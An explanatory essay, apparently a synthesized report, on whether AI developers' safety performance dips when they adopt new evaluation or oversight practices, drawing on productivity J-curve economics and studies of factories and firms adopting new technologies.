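# The J-curve and the build-up of safety capabilities at AI developers

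## What is the J-curve, and what would it predict for safety work?

The productivity J-curve is a pattern in which a firm's productivity falls for a time after it adopts a new technology or way of working, then rises above its starting level. Plotted against time, productivity roughly traces the letter J. Economists use the idea mainly to explain why large technological changes, such as electricity and computers, took so long to show up in productivity figures.

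AI developers may face something similar when they change how they test and supervise their models. If a new safety practice follows the same curve, a developer that adopts it could get worse at preventing harm for some months before getting better.

### Evaluation and oversight

Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. Before a release, for example, a team may give the model hacking tasks to see whether it could help a criminal break into a company's network. Red-teaming is a looser form of evaluation in which testers try anything they can think of to make the model misbehave.

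Oversight covers the checks on a model while it is working, and on the people who decide what to do with it. A developer may run a monitoring system, often a second AI model, that reads the actions of a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software on its own) and flags suspicious ones for a person to review. Oversight also includes rules such as requiring a named executive to approve the test results before a release. Many of these practices work only alongside other practices, which economists call complementary practices. For example, a monitoring system achieves little if nobody has decided who reads the alerts and who may shut the agent down.

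An imaginary developer has an evaluation team of eight people, who test four new model versions a month and write a report on each. Every version has ten serious faults, such as a readiness to give working instructions for a poison, and the team finds six of them using its test suite (its standing collection of tests). The developer fixes every fault the team finds, so it fixes 24 of the 40 faults each month and the other 16 reach users.

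The team now replaces the suite with a better one. For three months, half the team writes new tests, learns to score the results and throws out ambiguous tests. The other four people can test only two versions a month with the old suite. If the developer still releases four versions a month, the team catches 12 of the 40 faults in them. Once the new suite is ready, it finds nine faults in every ten, and the team catches 36 a month. The fall from 24 faults caught a month to 12, followed by the rise to 36, is a J-curve.

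### Where the curve comes from

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) seeks to explain Robert Solow's 1987 observation that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. ("J-curve" is also the name of an older pattern in which a country's trade balance worsens after its currency loses value and then improves.) The paper's explanation concerns general purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. To get much out of one, a firm has to redesign its processes, train its workers and adapt its software. This intangible investment uses labour and money that the accounts record, but it creates assets that they mostly leave out.

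In the early years, therefore, measured productivity growth understates true growth. Later, the hidden assets help to make goods that the accounts include, so measured growth overstates true growth. This later stage can take a long time to arrive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing earlier historical work, note that factory owners took a generation to work out layouts that made full use of electric power.

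In that paper the J describes an error in measurement, so a firm on the curve might be improving the whole time. Other writers have since used the term for a real loss. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a paper on how AI know-how spreads between firms, credits the same economists with the idea that adopters often go through "a temporary dip in efficiency". *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this stronger reading some support, attributing early losses among American manufacturers to costly adjustment as well as to mismeasurement. Brynjolfsson is an author of both that paper and the original one, so the wider use of the term is not simply a misreading by outsiders.

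Real adjustment costs are the output or quality that a firm loses while it changes people, tools and routines. In safety work, a gap in the accounts hurts nobody, but adjustment costs could hurt someone if the developer loses the ability to catch dangerous behaviour.

### What a firm knows how to do

A second set of ideas comes from development economists who study upgrading. They want to know why many firms in poorer countries do not copy technologies and products that already exist elsewhere, although in principle they could. An AI developer is in a similar position when it adopts a testing method from a rival or an incident procedure from aviation, because the practice already exists but the developer still has to make it work in its own organization.

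Verhoogen (2022), in *Firm-Level Upgrading in Developing Countries*, reviews this research and gives it a common framework. Without its subscripts, the core of it is a production function:

Y = F(M, λ)

Y is the firm's output, M is the set of inputs it uses (materials, labour, machines), and λ is its capability, which raises output for any given inputs. Skilled labour that a firm can hire on the market belongs in M, while capability has to come from deliberate investment or experience. On this view, a developer that recruits ten safety researchers has added to M but may still lack the know-how to use them well.

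Economists have used the word "upgrading" in four senses, which Verhoogen separates:

- Learning is a gain in know-how. A safety team might learn to tell a harmless oddity in a test result from a warning sign.
- Technology adoption is the use of a technique new to the firm, and techniques include management practices. A new monitoring system counts, and so does a new approval rule.
- Quality upgrading is a rise in the average quality of what the firm produces, such as evaluations that find more of the faults present.
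- Product innovation is the making of something the firm has not made before, such as a developer's first assessment of whether its models could sabotage its own research.

Adoption and learning often occur together, but not always. A firm can adopt a technique it already knew about and learn nothing. Likewise, a developer can switch on a monitoring system and announce it without getting better at interpreting what the system flags. The rising part of a J-curve depends on learning, and announcing a new practice is evidence only of adoption.

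*Rich Trades, Scarce Capabilities* (Sutton, 2001) defines a firm's capability by the highest quality it can achieve and its productivity, and locates much of that capability in tacit knowledge that the workforce holds jointly. Sutton describes a firm as a list of tasks. As long as one employee can do a task, others can learn it easily, but if everyone who can do it leaves, the firm has to learn or invent it again. Applied to the imaginary evaluation team, this suggests that changing the test suite could do real damage if the two people who know which of the old tests give false alarms move to the new project, or resign, before anyone else has learned it. A new suite may also raise quality while lowering productivity, if it finds more faults but takes twice as many hours to run.

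In discussions of AI, "capability" can also mean model capability. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), for example, uses the word for the technical capacities of AI systems, including performance, autonomy and tool use. Organisational capability is what a firm knows how to do with given inputs. According to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper about replacing staff with AI, this includes diagnosing new kinds of failure, reading ambiguous signals, knowing a system's history and training successors, as well as finishing tasks. Organisations often discover the value of such skills only when something breaks, according to the same paper. This makes the skills easy to neglect in a year when little goes wrong.

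Safety capability is the kind of organisational capability that lets a developer find, prevent and respond to dangerous behaviour or misuse of its models. Safety performance is how well the developer prevents, catches and contains failures in a given period. Performance can fall while safety capability stays the same, because model capability keeps changing. If a developer replaces its tests in the same quarter that its models become much better at hacking, more failures may get through because of the models' improvement alone, and it would be wrong to blame the new tests.

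### Three things a "dip" can mean

If someone at the imaginary developer says the new test suite has caused a dip, they might be talking about measurement, research pace or safety.

A measurement dip occurs when staff do valuable work that the chosen measure leaves out. If managers count test reports per person, a month spent writing better tests looks like a month without work. Verhoogen's 2021 version of the review describes an example from outside AI. Atkin and colleagues gave a random selection of Egyptian rug producers their first export contracts. Exports, quality and profits rose, but the area of rug woven per hour fell because the producers were taking more care. When weavers with and without export experience made identical rugs under laboratory conditions, those with export experience were no slower and their rugs were better. Someone who looked only at area per hour would have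 concluded that these firms were getting worse.

A pace dip is a fall in how fast the developer trains, tests and releases models. The company loses money and perhaps its lead over competitors, but safety performance can hold steady or even improve. In a safety dip, safety performance itself falls, and more of the models' dangerous behaviour gets past the developer's checks.

The same change of test suite can produce any of these, depending on what the developer does during the three months. It could hire four extra people to write the new tests while the original eight carry on as before. Or it could keep the team at eight and either hold back each version until someone has tested it or release on schedule.

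| Situation | Reports per person per month | Versions released per month | Faults caught | Faults reaching users per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.50 | 4 | 24 of 40 | 16 |
| During: hire four extra people | 0.33 | 4 | 24 of 40 | 16 |
| During: hold back untested versions | 0.25 | 2 | 12 of 20 | 8 |
| During: release on schedule | 0.25 | 4 | 12 of 40 | 28 |
| New suite in use, team of eight | 0.50 | 4 | 36 of 40 | 4 |

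Reports per person fall in all three versions of the transition, so a manager cannot tell from that figure whether users are in more danger. The figure also doesn't show the eventual gain, because it only returns to 0.50 when the new suite is catching 50 per cent more faults than the old one did. Only the developer that releases on schedule has a safety dip. Holding versions back halves the pace of release and leaves the share of faults caught at 60 per cent.

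In its original form, the J-curve predicts only a measurement dip for safety work. The broader version, with real adjustment costs, predicts that the developer will lose something, but not whether the loss will fall on the budget, the release schedule or the users. Where it falls depends largely on whether the old check stays in force until the new one is ready. However, the example assumes that the old suite works as well as ever with half the team running it, and a distracted or depleted team might do worse.

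### Expecting a dip and accepting one

Answering the descriptive question of whether adoption causes a dip does not settle the normative question of whether developers should plan for one and put up with it.

Verhoogen warns against presuming that upgrading is the best choice for a firm, since acquiring know-how takes resources and a technique that suits one firm may not suit another. The review quotes Foster and Rosenzweig's point that farmers who use a lot of fertiliser may earn much more than those who use little, but it does not follow that more farmers should use more. Similarly, one AI developer's good record with a particular monitoring system would not show that a smaller developer, with fewer people to read the alerts, should install it.

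A firm can sometimes benefit from knowingly accepting a loss. Sutton describes Indian machine-tool makers whose customers still wanted an older generation of machine. At least one of them was designing the next generation anyway, although sales would never cover the design cost, because the work would build up its capability. This is the most favourable precedent for a developer that wants to persist through a temporary dip in safety. But the machine-tool maker was risking its own money, whereas much of the harm from a safety dip may fall on users and on people who have never used the product, who have not agreed to bear it so that the developer can have better safety tests later.

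A manager who expects a J-curve can explain away poor results for a long time, because in its first months a practice that will help later can look exactly like one that is simply bad. The expectation is useful only if the developer states in advance how far it will let results fall and by what date it expects them to recover.

No AI developer appears to have published a record of its safety performance before, during and after adopting a new evaluation or oversight practice. Such a record would need a consistent measure, such as the share of deliberately planted faults that the developer's checks catch each month. Without such a record, the evidence for or against a dip in safety has to come from economic theory, other industries and what developers have disclosed about particular changes. The disclosures are the most directly relevant of these, but developers also have the most control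 over them.

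## Why can productivity seem to fall while know-how is being built?

Productivity can look lower than it is when know-how is left out of the accounts. In slides from 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the J-curve a "(mis-)measurement phenomenon". They use a model to work out when the error appears, whether it makes productivity look too low or too high, and how large it might be.

### Productivity as a remainder

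The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, part of the US agency's handbook of methods, defines total factor productivity as a comparison of the goods and services an economy produces with the labour, capital and other inputs that go into them. Economists usually start from a production function:

Y = A · F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour and A is total factor productivity. A plays much the same part as λ in Verhoogen's equation, though economists usually calculate it for an industry or a whole economy. Nobody can observe A directly, so they work out its growth by subtraction:

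g(A) = g(Y) − s(K)·g(K) − s(L)·g(L)

Here g is a yearly growth rate, and s(K) and s(L) are the shares of output paid for capital and labour. The result is called the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, who also observed that computers were not showing up in the productivity statistics. The formula assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input would double output.

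The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that the output of private businesses outside farming grew by 2.6 per cent in 2025. Capital grew by 2.7 per cent and labour by 1.1 per cent, giving a weighted combined growth of 1.7 per cent. Subtracting this from output growth leaves 0.8 per cent for total factor productivity (the figures are rounded).

Measured productivity is a remainder, so it includes the effects of anything the statisticians left out. Better technology and management raise it, but so does any input they overlooked, and any output they overlooked lowers it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat an old description of this remainder as a "measure of our ignorance".

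American statistics already treat software and research as capital, but they mostly leave out the intangible investment that goes with them. If a firm buys a program for $1 million and spends another $5 million teaching people to use it, the accounts show a $1 million asset and a lot of expensive labour that appears to have produced little.

### Ten evaluators build a new test suite

Suppose a team of ten evaluators produces 100 units of testing a quarter, where a unit is a fixed amount of useful testing. In the second quarter, two of them stop testing to build a new test suite, and the other eight produce 80 units. In the third quarter, all ten use the new suite and produce 115 units.

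| Quarter | Testing | Suite-building, valued at cost | Total output | Change in testing per person | Change in total output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| Second | 80 | 20 | 100 | −20% | 0% |
| Third | 115 | 0 | 115 | +44% | +15% |

A manager who counts only testing sees productivity fall by a fifth and then jump by 44 per cent. But if the two builders' work in the second quarter is worth the 20 units of testing they would otherwise have done, the team's total output did not change that quarter.

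The manager also misreads the third quarter. Of the 35 extra units, 20 come from the builders' return to testing and 15 from the suite they built three months earlier. The manager credits all 35 to the third quarter, as though everyone had suddenly become better at the job. Growth accounting would count the finished suite as an input, like a new machine, and subtract its 15 units. That leaves 100 units from ten people, the same as in the first quarter, so the team's underlying productivity never changed.

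### Missing output, then missing input

The model makes the same two corrections for a whole economy. It replaces the first production function with a fuller one:

Y + φI = B · G(K, U, L)

In this equation, I is the year's intangible investment, φ is its price, U is firms' stock of intangible assets, and B is true productivity. The investment is on the left because firms produce it, and the stock is on the right because they use it to produce other things. In the evaluators' second quarter, Y is 80 and φI is 20, and in the third quarter, U is the finished suite.

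Subtracting true productivity growth from the official kind gives the error:

g(A) − g(B) = η·[g(A) − g(I)] + (1 − η)·s(U)·g(U)

In this equation, η is the share of true output that consists of uncounted investment, and s(U) is the intangible stock's earnings as a fraction of counted output. The first term, the error from missing output, is negative whenever intangible investment grows faster than measured productivity, as it usually does when firms first adopt a technology. The second term, the error from a missing input, is positive as long as the stock is growing, because statisticians count the extra goods but not the know-how that helped to make them.

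Some invented numbers show how the balance can shift:

| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Measured productivity growth, g(A) | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Uncounted share of true output, η | 10% | 10% |
| Growth of intangible investment, g(I) | 20% | 3% |
| Earnings of the intangible stock, s(U) | 5% | 25% |
| Growth of the intangible stock, g(U) | 10% | 6% |
| Error from missing output | −1.90 points | −0.10 points |
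| Error from missing input | +0.45 points | +1.35 points |
| True productivity growth, g(B) | 2.45% | 0.75% |

Measured growth doubles between the two periods, while true growth falls by more than two thirds. Someone with only the official figures would think the economy had struggled and then recovered.

The errors tend to come in this order, though this isn't mathematically necessary, because firms have to build an asset before they can use it. At the start, they invest a good deal and have hardly any stock. Later, investment levels off and the stock is large. Once both grow at the same steady rate, the error in measured growth nearly disappears.

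### How much investment is hidden

No statistical agency publishes a figure for U, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a company above the replacement cost of its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of assets that its accounts omit. They tested this on listed American companies between 1962 and 2017. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about $1 of market value, while each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with $1.50 to $2.80, depending on which other factors they controlled for. They concluded that each dollar of research brings roughly another dollar of hidden assets.

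They did not have similar company data for computers and software, so they assumed that each dollar of either went with $10 of market value. This implies nine dollars of hidden assets for every dollar of computers or software. Earlier research had estimated the market value at about $12, with a standard error of $4.

On that assumption, American total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The first figure comes from the working paper. The second is also in the 2021 published version, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute it to intangibles related to computer hardware and software. Software accounts for most of the gap. Correcting for software alone raises the level of productivity by about 12.4 per cent at the start of 2017, and correcting for hardware alone raises it by 3.2 per cent at the end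 of 2016. Correcting for research lowers it by 1.6 per cent at the end of 2017.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the multiplier of ten. When the paper repeats the calculation with five, three and two, the gap shrinks each time. The method also relies on investors pricing companies correctly, so a bubble in technology shares would look like a surge in hidden know-how. The extra market value may also partly reflect real adjustment costs, which the paper counts as a kind of intangible asset on the grounds that a competitor would have to pay them too. So even in the original model, some of the "hidden investment" may be disruption.

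Evidence from other countries gives the J-curve hypothesis some support. Nonnis and Tonogi tested it on data from five advanced economies and found that the conventional method understated productivity growth in the 2010s.

### When hidden investment produces no J

Research spending comes with many unmeasured assets but almost no J-curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that American firms have invested in research at a stable rate for decades, so the output that statisticians miss each year roughly cancels the input they miss.

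The same should hold for a safety team. If two of the ten evaluators always spent their time improving the tests, the measured amount of testing would be lower than it could be, but it would not dip, because the team would never shift evaluators from testing to improvement. Since a J-curve follows a burst of investment, a developer that improves its evaluations a little every month might never see one, however much the improvements help.

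The model also failed to explain the slowdown in US productivity growth, as many economists had hoped it would. Measured growth fell from 1.63 per cent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 per cent in 2005–2017. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues included hidden investment, they found a larger fall, from 2.20 per cent to 0.71 per cent. Firms had been making hidden investments in both periods, so the correction raised both figures, but it raised the earlier one more.

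The same test applies when a manager blames a bad quarter on the team building things that the figures don't count. The amount of this uncounted work must have risen that quarter by enough to account for the fall. If the amount is the same every quarter, it can't explain why the figures fell in this one.

### Has the curve turned for AI itself?

The use of AI across the economy shows how hard it can be to tell where one is on the curve. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that the country was moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase". In October, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) that productivity in that sector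 had grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived.

Economists on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board are more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. The official figures for 2025 don't settle the matter, but they fit poorly with a harvest phase, in which the hidden stock should be pushing up growth in total factor productivity. Preliminary figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in March show that this growth slowed from 1.5 per cent in 2024 to 0.8 per cent in 2025.

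These economists have decades of national data and still disagree about whether the curve has turned upward. A developer with three or four quarters of figures on a single team would find it much harder to tell whether its own curve has.

### From testing output to safety

The early fall in this model is largely an accounting error, so even much stronger economic evidence for the J-curve would not show that safety gets worse when a developer adopts a new practice.

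However, the ten evaluators did carry out 20 fewer units of testing in the second quarter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write of "measurable output forgone" in the early years of a technology. In their model, a new test suite worth 20 units fully offsets 20 units of lost testing. That is reasonable for national income, where an asset that pays off next year is worth something today. It is less reasonable for safety, because a person harmed by an AI model released in the second quarter gains nothing from better tests in the third.

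So the manager's productivity figure is misleading, even though the count of 80 units is correct. How much is lost depends on what the missing 20 would have caught. The evaluators may lose very little if they drop only tests that duplicate others, but they could miss the most serious fault of the year if they skip the hacking tests on a model that is unusually good at hacking.

A developer can remove much of the accounting error with little effort by recording the time staff spend building tests separately from the time they spend running them. These records would not measure the output lost to confusion during the changeover, which is a real adjustment cost, or correct for a change in how many failures people notice and report.

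### What the later rise depends on

The new suite has to add enough testing to make up for the 20 units the team gave up for it. It adds 15 units a quarter, so the team is still 5 units behind after one quarter of use and 10 ahead after two. If the suite added only 3 units a quarter, the team would need seven quarters to catch up.

A suite that tests for the wrong things may add nothing, in which case the fall to 80 was a real loss and the manager who counted only testing was right. The correction in the table is valid only if two people's work for a quarter produces something worth what it cost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can look to share prices for a sign that investors think an investment is worth its cost, but a developer's internal tests have no market price. A team that values its own unfinished work at cost can therefore keep reporting steady output without building anything useful.

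The suite also has to last. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that capital loses its productive capacity over time through wear, breakdown and obsolescence. Tests of AI models are particularly prone to obsolescence. For example, once every new model passes a hacking test, the test can no longer show which is the most dangerous.

Suppose each suite works for a year, and two evaluators spend the last quarter of each year building its replacement while the other eight test with the current one. The team produces 115 units in each of the first three quarters and 92 in the fourth, or 437 a year, compared with 400 without a suite. If each suite lasts only one quarter, two people must always be building the next one. Output then falls from 100 units a quarter to 80 while they build the first suite, and stays at 92 after that.

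Building a new suite might be worthwhile even if it becomes obsolete in three months. The comparison assumes that the old suite would have kept delivering 100 units of useful testing a quarter, but if models are improving fast enough to make a new suite obsolete that quickly, the old one is probably becoming obsolete too.

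## Do firms that upgrade really get worse first?

Some do. American factories that adopted AI became less productive at first, and the older ones seem to have made the drop worse by giving up management practices that worked. But Indian textile plants that adopted better management became more productive within a year.

### American factories that adopted AI

The most detailed evidence comes from McElheran and colleagues, who worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory survey of manufacturers. Their main data cover about 28,500 factories in 2021. The average factory was 29 years old and had about 170 workers. They also compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, and tracked the survivors' growth until 2021.

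The survey predates ChatGPT, so the AI it covers mostly makes predictions, such as machine vision that spots defects and software that forecasts when a machine will break down. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 22.8 per cent of factories used any AI.

McElheran and colleagues scored each factory on how much AI it used, and expressed differences between factories in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Factories that used more AI also produced more, but big factories tend to do both, and the advantage vanished when the comparison allowed for size and industry. After also allowing for management, machinery and other digital technology, an AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity.

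In the companion paper, a factory's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. This gives some reason to doubt that AI only looked harmful because struggling factories had turned to it for help.

McElheran and colleagues also used the data on firms to compare each firm with itself at two dates. Assuming that hardly any manufacturer used AI in 2012, they found that an increase in AI use of one standard deviation by 2017 was associated with a productivity loss of about 2 per cent. Lasting differences between firms, such as a good location, cannot explain this result.

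### Where the 44 per cent comes from

The same paper also reports a much larger loss, 44 per cent, from an estimate that tries to account for factories choosing whether to use AI. If the best-run factories are the most eager to adopt it, their good management could hide some of the damage. The 44 per cent figure is easy to misread as the typical loss from adopting AI.

To get round this, economists look for an instrumental variable, something that nudges a factory towards AI but affects its productivity in no other way. McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers to a question about barriers to AI. About 12 per cent of managers named a lack of AI expertise. Factories whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and their output per worker was about 6 per cent lower. If AI accounts for that whole gap, dividing the gap by the difference in AI use gives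 the effect of one standard deviation:

−0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77

The productivity gap is in natural logarithms, so −0.77 means that output per worker fell by about 54 per cent. The same method gives a 44 per cent fall in total factor productivity, which also accounts for machinery and buildings.

| Comparison | Productivity change for one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| Similar factories in 2021 | −1.3% |
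| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | −1.9% |
| Factories in 2021 whose AI use depended on expertise | −44% |

The 44 per cent applies only to factories that would use a lot of AI if they had the expertise and little if they didn't. McElheran and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of the sample fits this description. These factories were 60 per cent less likely than the average factory to keep most of their information in digital form, and 48 per cent less likely to share a site with the firm's headquarters. Factories that would have adopted AI anyway, because they were so well placed to use it, do not affect the estimate.

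The method also multiplies the productivity gap between factories with and without the expertise by twelve, because having the expertise was associated with only a twelfth of a standard deviation more AI use. If factories with no shortage of expertise were 1 per cent less productive for some unrelated reason, this alone would add about 12 log points to the estimated loss.

McElheran and colleagues tested for this kind of error in workshops that make varied products to order and in single-site firms, two groups of factories where expertise made no clear difference to AI use. If expertise affects productivity only through AI use, it should have no effect in these groups, and they found no significant one. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the one in the full sample.

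The method also implies that one standard deviation more AI use costs a factory about $11 million in profit, roughly what the average factory earned. It is implausible that losses this large were common. Taken together, the results more plausibly suggest an average loss of 1 or 2 per cent, with much heavier losses at a minority of badly prepared factories.

At least part of the loss seems to have been real disruption, not just the mismeasurement that the original J-curve model describes. Factories that used more AI built up larger stocks of half-finished goods, as one would expect if some stages of production no longer kept pace with others. They also bought more robots and cut their workforces. These results come from the same instrumental variable, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

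### Faster growth among the survivors

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8 per cent more growth in employment, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 per cent. Sales grew by an extra 0.5 per cent and output per worker by an extra 0.3 per cent. Younger firms gained more than older ones.

A firm follows a J-curve only if it ends up above its starting point, which faster growth alone does not guarantee. McElheran and colleagues did not know the year in which each firm adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they could not tell when the gains overtook the losses. Their figures suggest that the average adopter had not yet made up its losses by 2021. Between 2012 and 2017, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with sales about 2.6 per cent lower, after controlling for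 the firm's workers and equipment. An extra 0.5 per cent of growth by 2021 would make up less than a fifth of that. The two estimates control for different things, so this comparison is only rough.

The growth figures also leave out firms that closed. Suppose ten factories each make 100 units a month. They adopt AI, and output falls to 90 at seven of them and to 50 at the other three, for an average of 78. The three then close, while the other seven recover to 105. The average for the factories open at each date goes from 100 to 78 to 105, which is a J-curve, but total output falls from 1,000 to 780 to 735.

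McElheran and colleagues compare surviving adopters with other surviving firms, which helps if adopting AI did not affect which firms closed. They accept that their estimates of later growth are probably still too favourable. Accounts of safety practices could have the same bias, since a developer has more reason to write about a monitoring system it kept than one it abandoned after a bad six months.

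### Dropping practices that worked

The losses fell mainly on older businesses. In the firm-level data, the estimated effect of AI on productivity is positive for young firms and turns negative at about age 13. Among factories, McElheran and colleagues found a large loss at those at least 25 years old. They found no clear loss at younger factories, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of as much as a third.

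Part of the explanation seems to be that the older factories stopped doing things that had worked. The census survey measures structured management, which includes tracking performance figures, setting targets and looking for the cause when something goes wrong. At older factories, one standard deviation more AI use lowered the management score by 0.83 standard deviations, relative to the effect at younger factories. In particular, reviews of performance figures by non-managers became less common, as did efforts to make sure workers knew the production targets.

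Practices like these help a firm use what its workers know. McElheran and colleagues cite an earlier study of an American car factory, where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve the process for everyone in a similar position. A factory that gives up such a system when it installs predictive software loses information that the software may not replace.

To estimate the cost, McElheran and colleagues took a figure from the Indian textile trial for how much structured management raises productivity, and multiplied it by the fall in the management score:

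0.83 × 0.477 ≈ 0.40

This figure is also in logarithms, and they convert it to a productivity loss of 32 per cent. Older factories' total loss from AI, again relative to younger ones, was 68 per cent, and they conclude that the dropped practices explain about half of it.

"Half" may be too high. McElheran and colleagues put the share at about a third in the April 2025 version of the paper, and the newer figures also give about a third if losses are measured in logarithms. Percentage losses compound, so a factory that loses 32 per cent of its productivity must lose another 53 per cent of what remains to be down 68 per cent overall. In logarithms, successive losses add up, and the dropped practices account for 0.40 of the total 1.13, or 35 per cent.

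The fall in the management score is uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from almost no fall to about twice the estimate. The result also comes from comparing different factories in 2021, not from observing individual factories give up their practices. Across the whole sample, factories with more structured production management used more AI, so AI users did not generally neglect management.

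Despite these doubts, this is the paper's most important finding for safety, because it points to a loss that firms could avoid. Firms can't avoid taking time to learn a new tool, but they can often keep the old practice going.

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer's staff read samples of a coding agent's work every week and catch 12 of the 20 dangerous actions it takes each month. The developer installs an automatic monitor, which is badly tuned at first and catches only eight, four of which the staff would have caught anyway. If the staff keep reading, the developer catches 16. If it ends the readings on the day the monitor starts, it catches eight. A manager who saw the figure drop from 12 to eight would probably blame the monitor, although the drop came from ending the readings.

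Age probably matters because older firms have more established routines to disrupt. But a safety team can come to depend on a routine within months, so it is not very reassuring that OpenAI and Anthropic are both younger than 13 years.

### Indian textile plants that improved at once

In India, firms gained the kind of practices that the older American factories seem to have lost. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants owned by large textile firms. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, as quality and efficiency improved and the plants held less stock. Within three years the firms had opened more plants.

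This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the American data, because the plants that got consultants were chosen at random and so were not, on average, better or more ambitious than the others to begin with.

According to an early draft of *Does Management Matter?*, the consultants spent a month diagnosing each plant's problems and then four months helping its managers carry out the recommendations. The changes covered quality control, stock, planning, staffing and the handling of orders. The comparison plants received only the month of diagnosis, which the researchers needed in order to collect performance data.

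A full-year figure could hide a bad few weeks near the start, so the trial does not rule out an early loss. But the gains outweighed any such loss within the year. This is a much better result than the J-curve would predict for firms changing so many routines at once.

Two features of the trial probably helped. The consultants did much of the extra work, so the plants' managers did not have to design the new system while running the old one. The plants also had less to lose. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted these profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information, which suggests that the consultants were mostly adding practices the plants did not have.

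### Pakistani football makers who didn't want to slow down

In another experiment, the firm stood to gain almost immediately, but the workers who had to make the change expected to lose. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues studied the football makers of Sialkot, Pakistan, in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017). Most footballs have 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Pentagons don't fit together without gaps, so cutters wasted at least a fifth of each sheet.

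The researchers designed a die that packs the pentagons more tightly, so a cutter could get about 272 from a sheet instead of about 250. This reduced the total cost of a ball by about 1 per cent, in an industry where the average profit margin was 8 per cent. In May 2012 they gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and expected them to start using it quickly. Fifteen months later, only five had made more than 1,000 balls with it.

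The cutters turned out to be the main obstacle. More than 90 per cent of the firms paid them purely by the piece, so they gained nothing from saving leather. The new die slowed them down while they learned to use it, which would have reduced their earnings. Some of them misled the owners about how useful the die was.

Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation with a second experiment. They randomly chose 15 of the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business. At each one, they explained the problem to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's pay for showing the owner that they could use the die. Thirteen of the 15 had not yet adopted it, and five of those did so within six months. None of the 13 non-adopters that got only a reminder and the offer of another demonstration adopted it. The numbers are small, but the difference is statistically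 significant.

The firms themselves need not have gone through a dip. At a typical firm, cutters' wages make up less than half a per cent of the cost of a ball. Even if the new die had permanently doubled the time it took to cut the pentagons, it would have added only about 0.15 per cent to costs while saving about 1 per cent on materials. A typical firm given the die for free could have recovered its other switching costs in about 22 days. The temporary loss would have fallen on the cutters, whose eventual speed with the new die was only slightly below their speed with the old one.

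An AI developer could create the same conflict by judging evaluators on how many reports they finish. Those evaluators might sincerely tell their managers that a better but slower test was a step backwards.

### When production has to slow down

Some upgrades force a firm to produce less for a while. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2012) builds a theory around switchover disruptions, periods in which a firm that has just adopted a technology produces well below its capacity. The Minneapolis Fed's *Creative Disruption* compares them to the trouble of changing mobile phone companies, but on the scale of a whole corporation.

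The cost of a switchover includes the profit on every sale that the firm loses or delays. In the 2008 version of the paper, Holmes, Levine and Schmitz point out that this cost is higher for a firm with more market power, because it charges more for each unit. Such a firm therefore has less reason to adopt.

Suppose two factories can each install a machine that would save $24,000 over its lifetime, but each would lose 2,000 sales during the changeover. One has many competitors and makes $2 on each sale, so the lost sales would cost it $4,000 and the machine is worth installing. The other is a monopolist and makes $15 on each sale, so the lost sales would cost it $30,000 and it keeps its old machine.

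By the same reasoning, a developer that earns a great deal from each week of a new model's sales loses a lot of revenue if it delays releases while it changes its safety tests. It may therefore put off the change, or it may change the tests without slowing releases, in which case the disruption would weaken the testing. The second possibility is an inference from the theory, which covers only the decision to adopt.

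If the theory is right and companies that expect severe disruption tend to avoid a new technology, those that adopt it will be the ones that expected to cope. Their losses could then understate what other companies would lose if a regulator made them adopt it.

### Two studies of large companies and banks

Two studies from 2026 looked for a J-curve in companies' accounts, and neither gives it firm support. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 510 large American companies between 2016 and 2025. They used a language model to score each company's AI adoption from 1 (no sign of it) to 5 (central to the business), based on what it wrote about AI in its annual reports.

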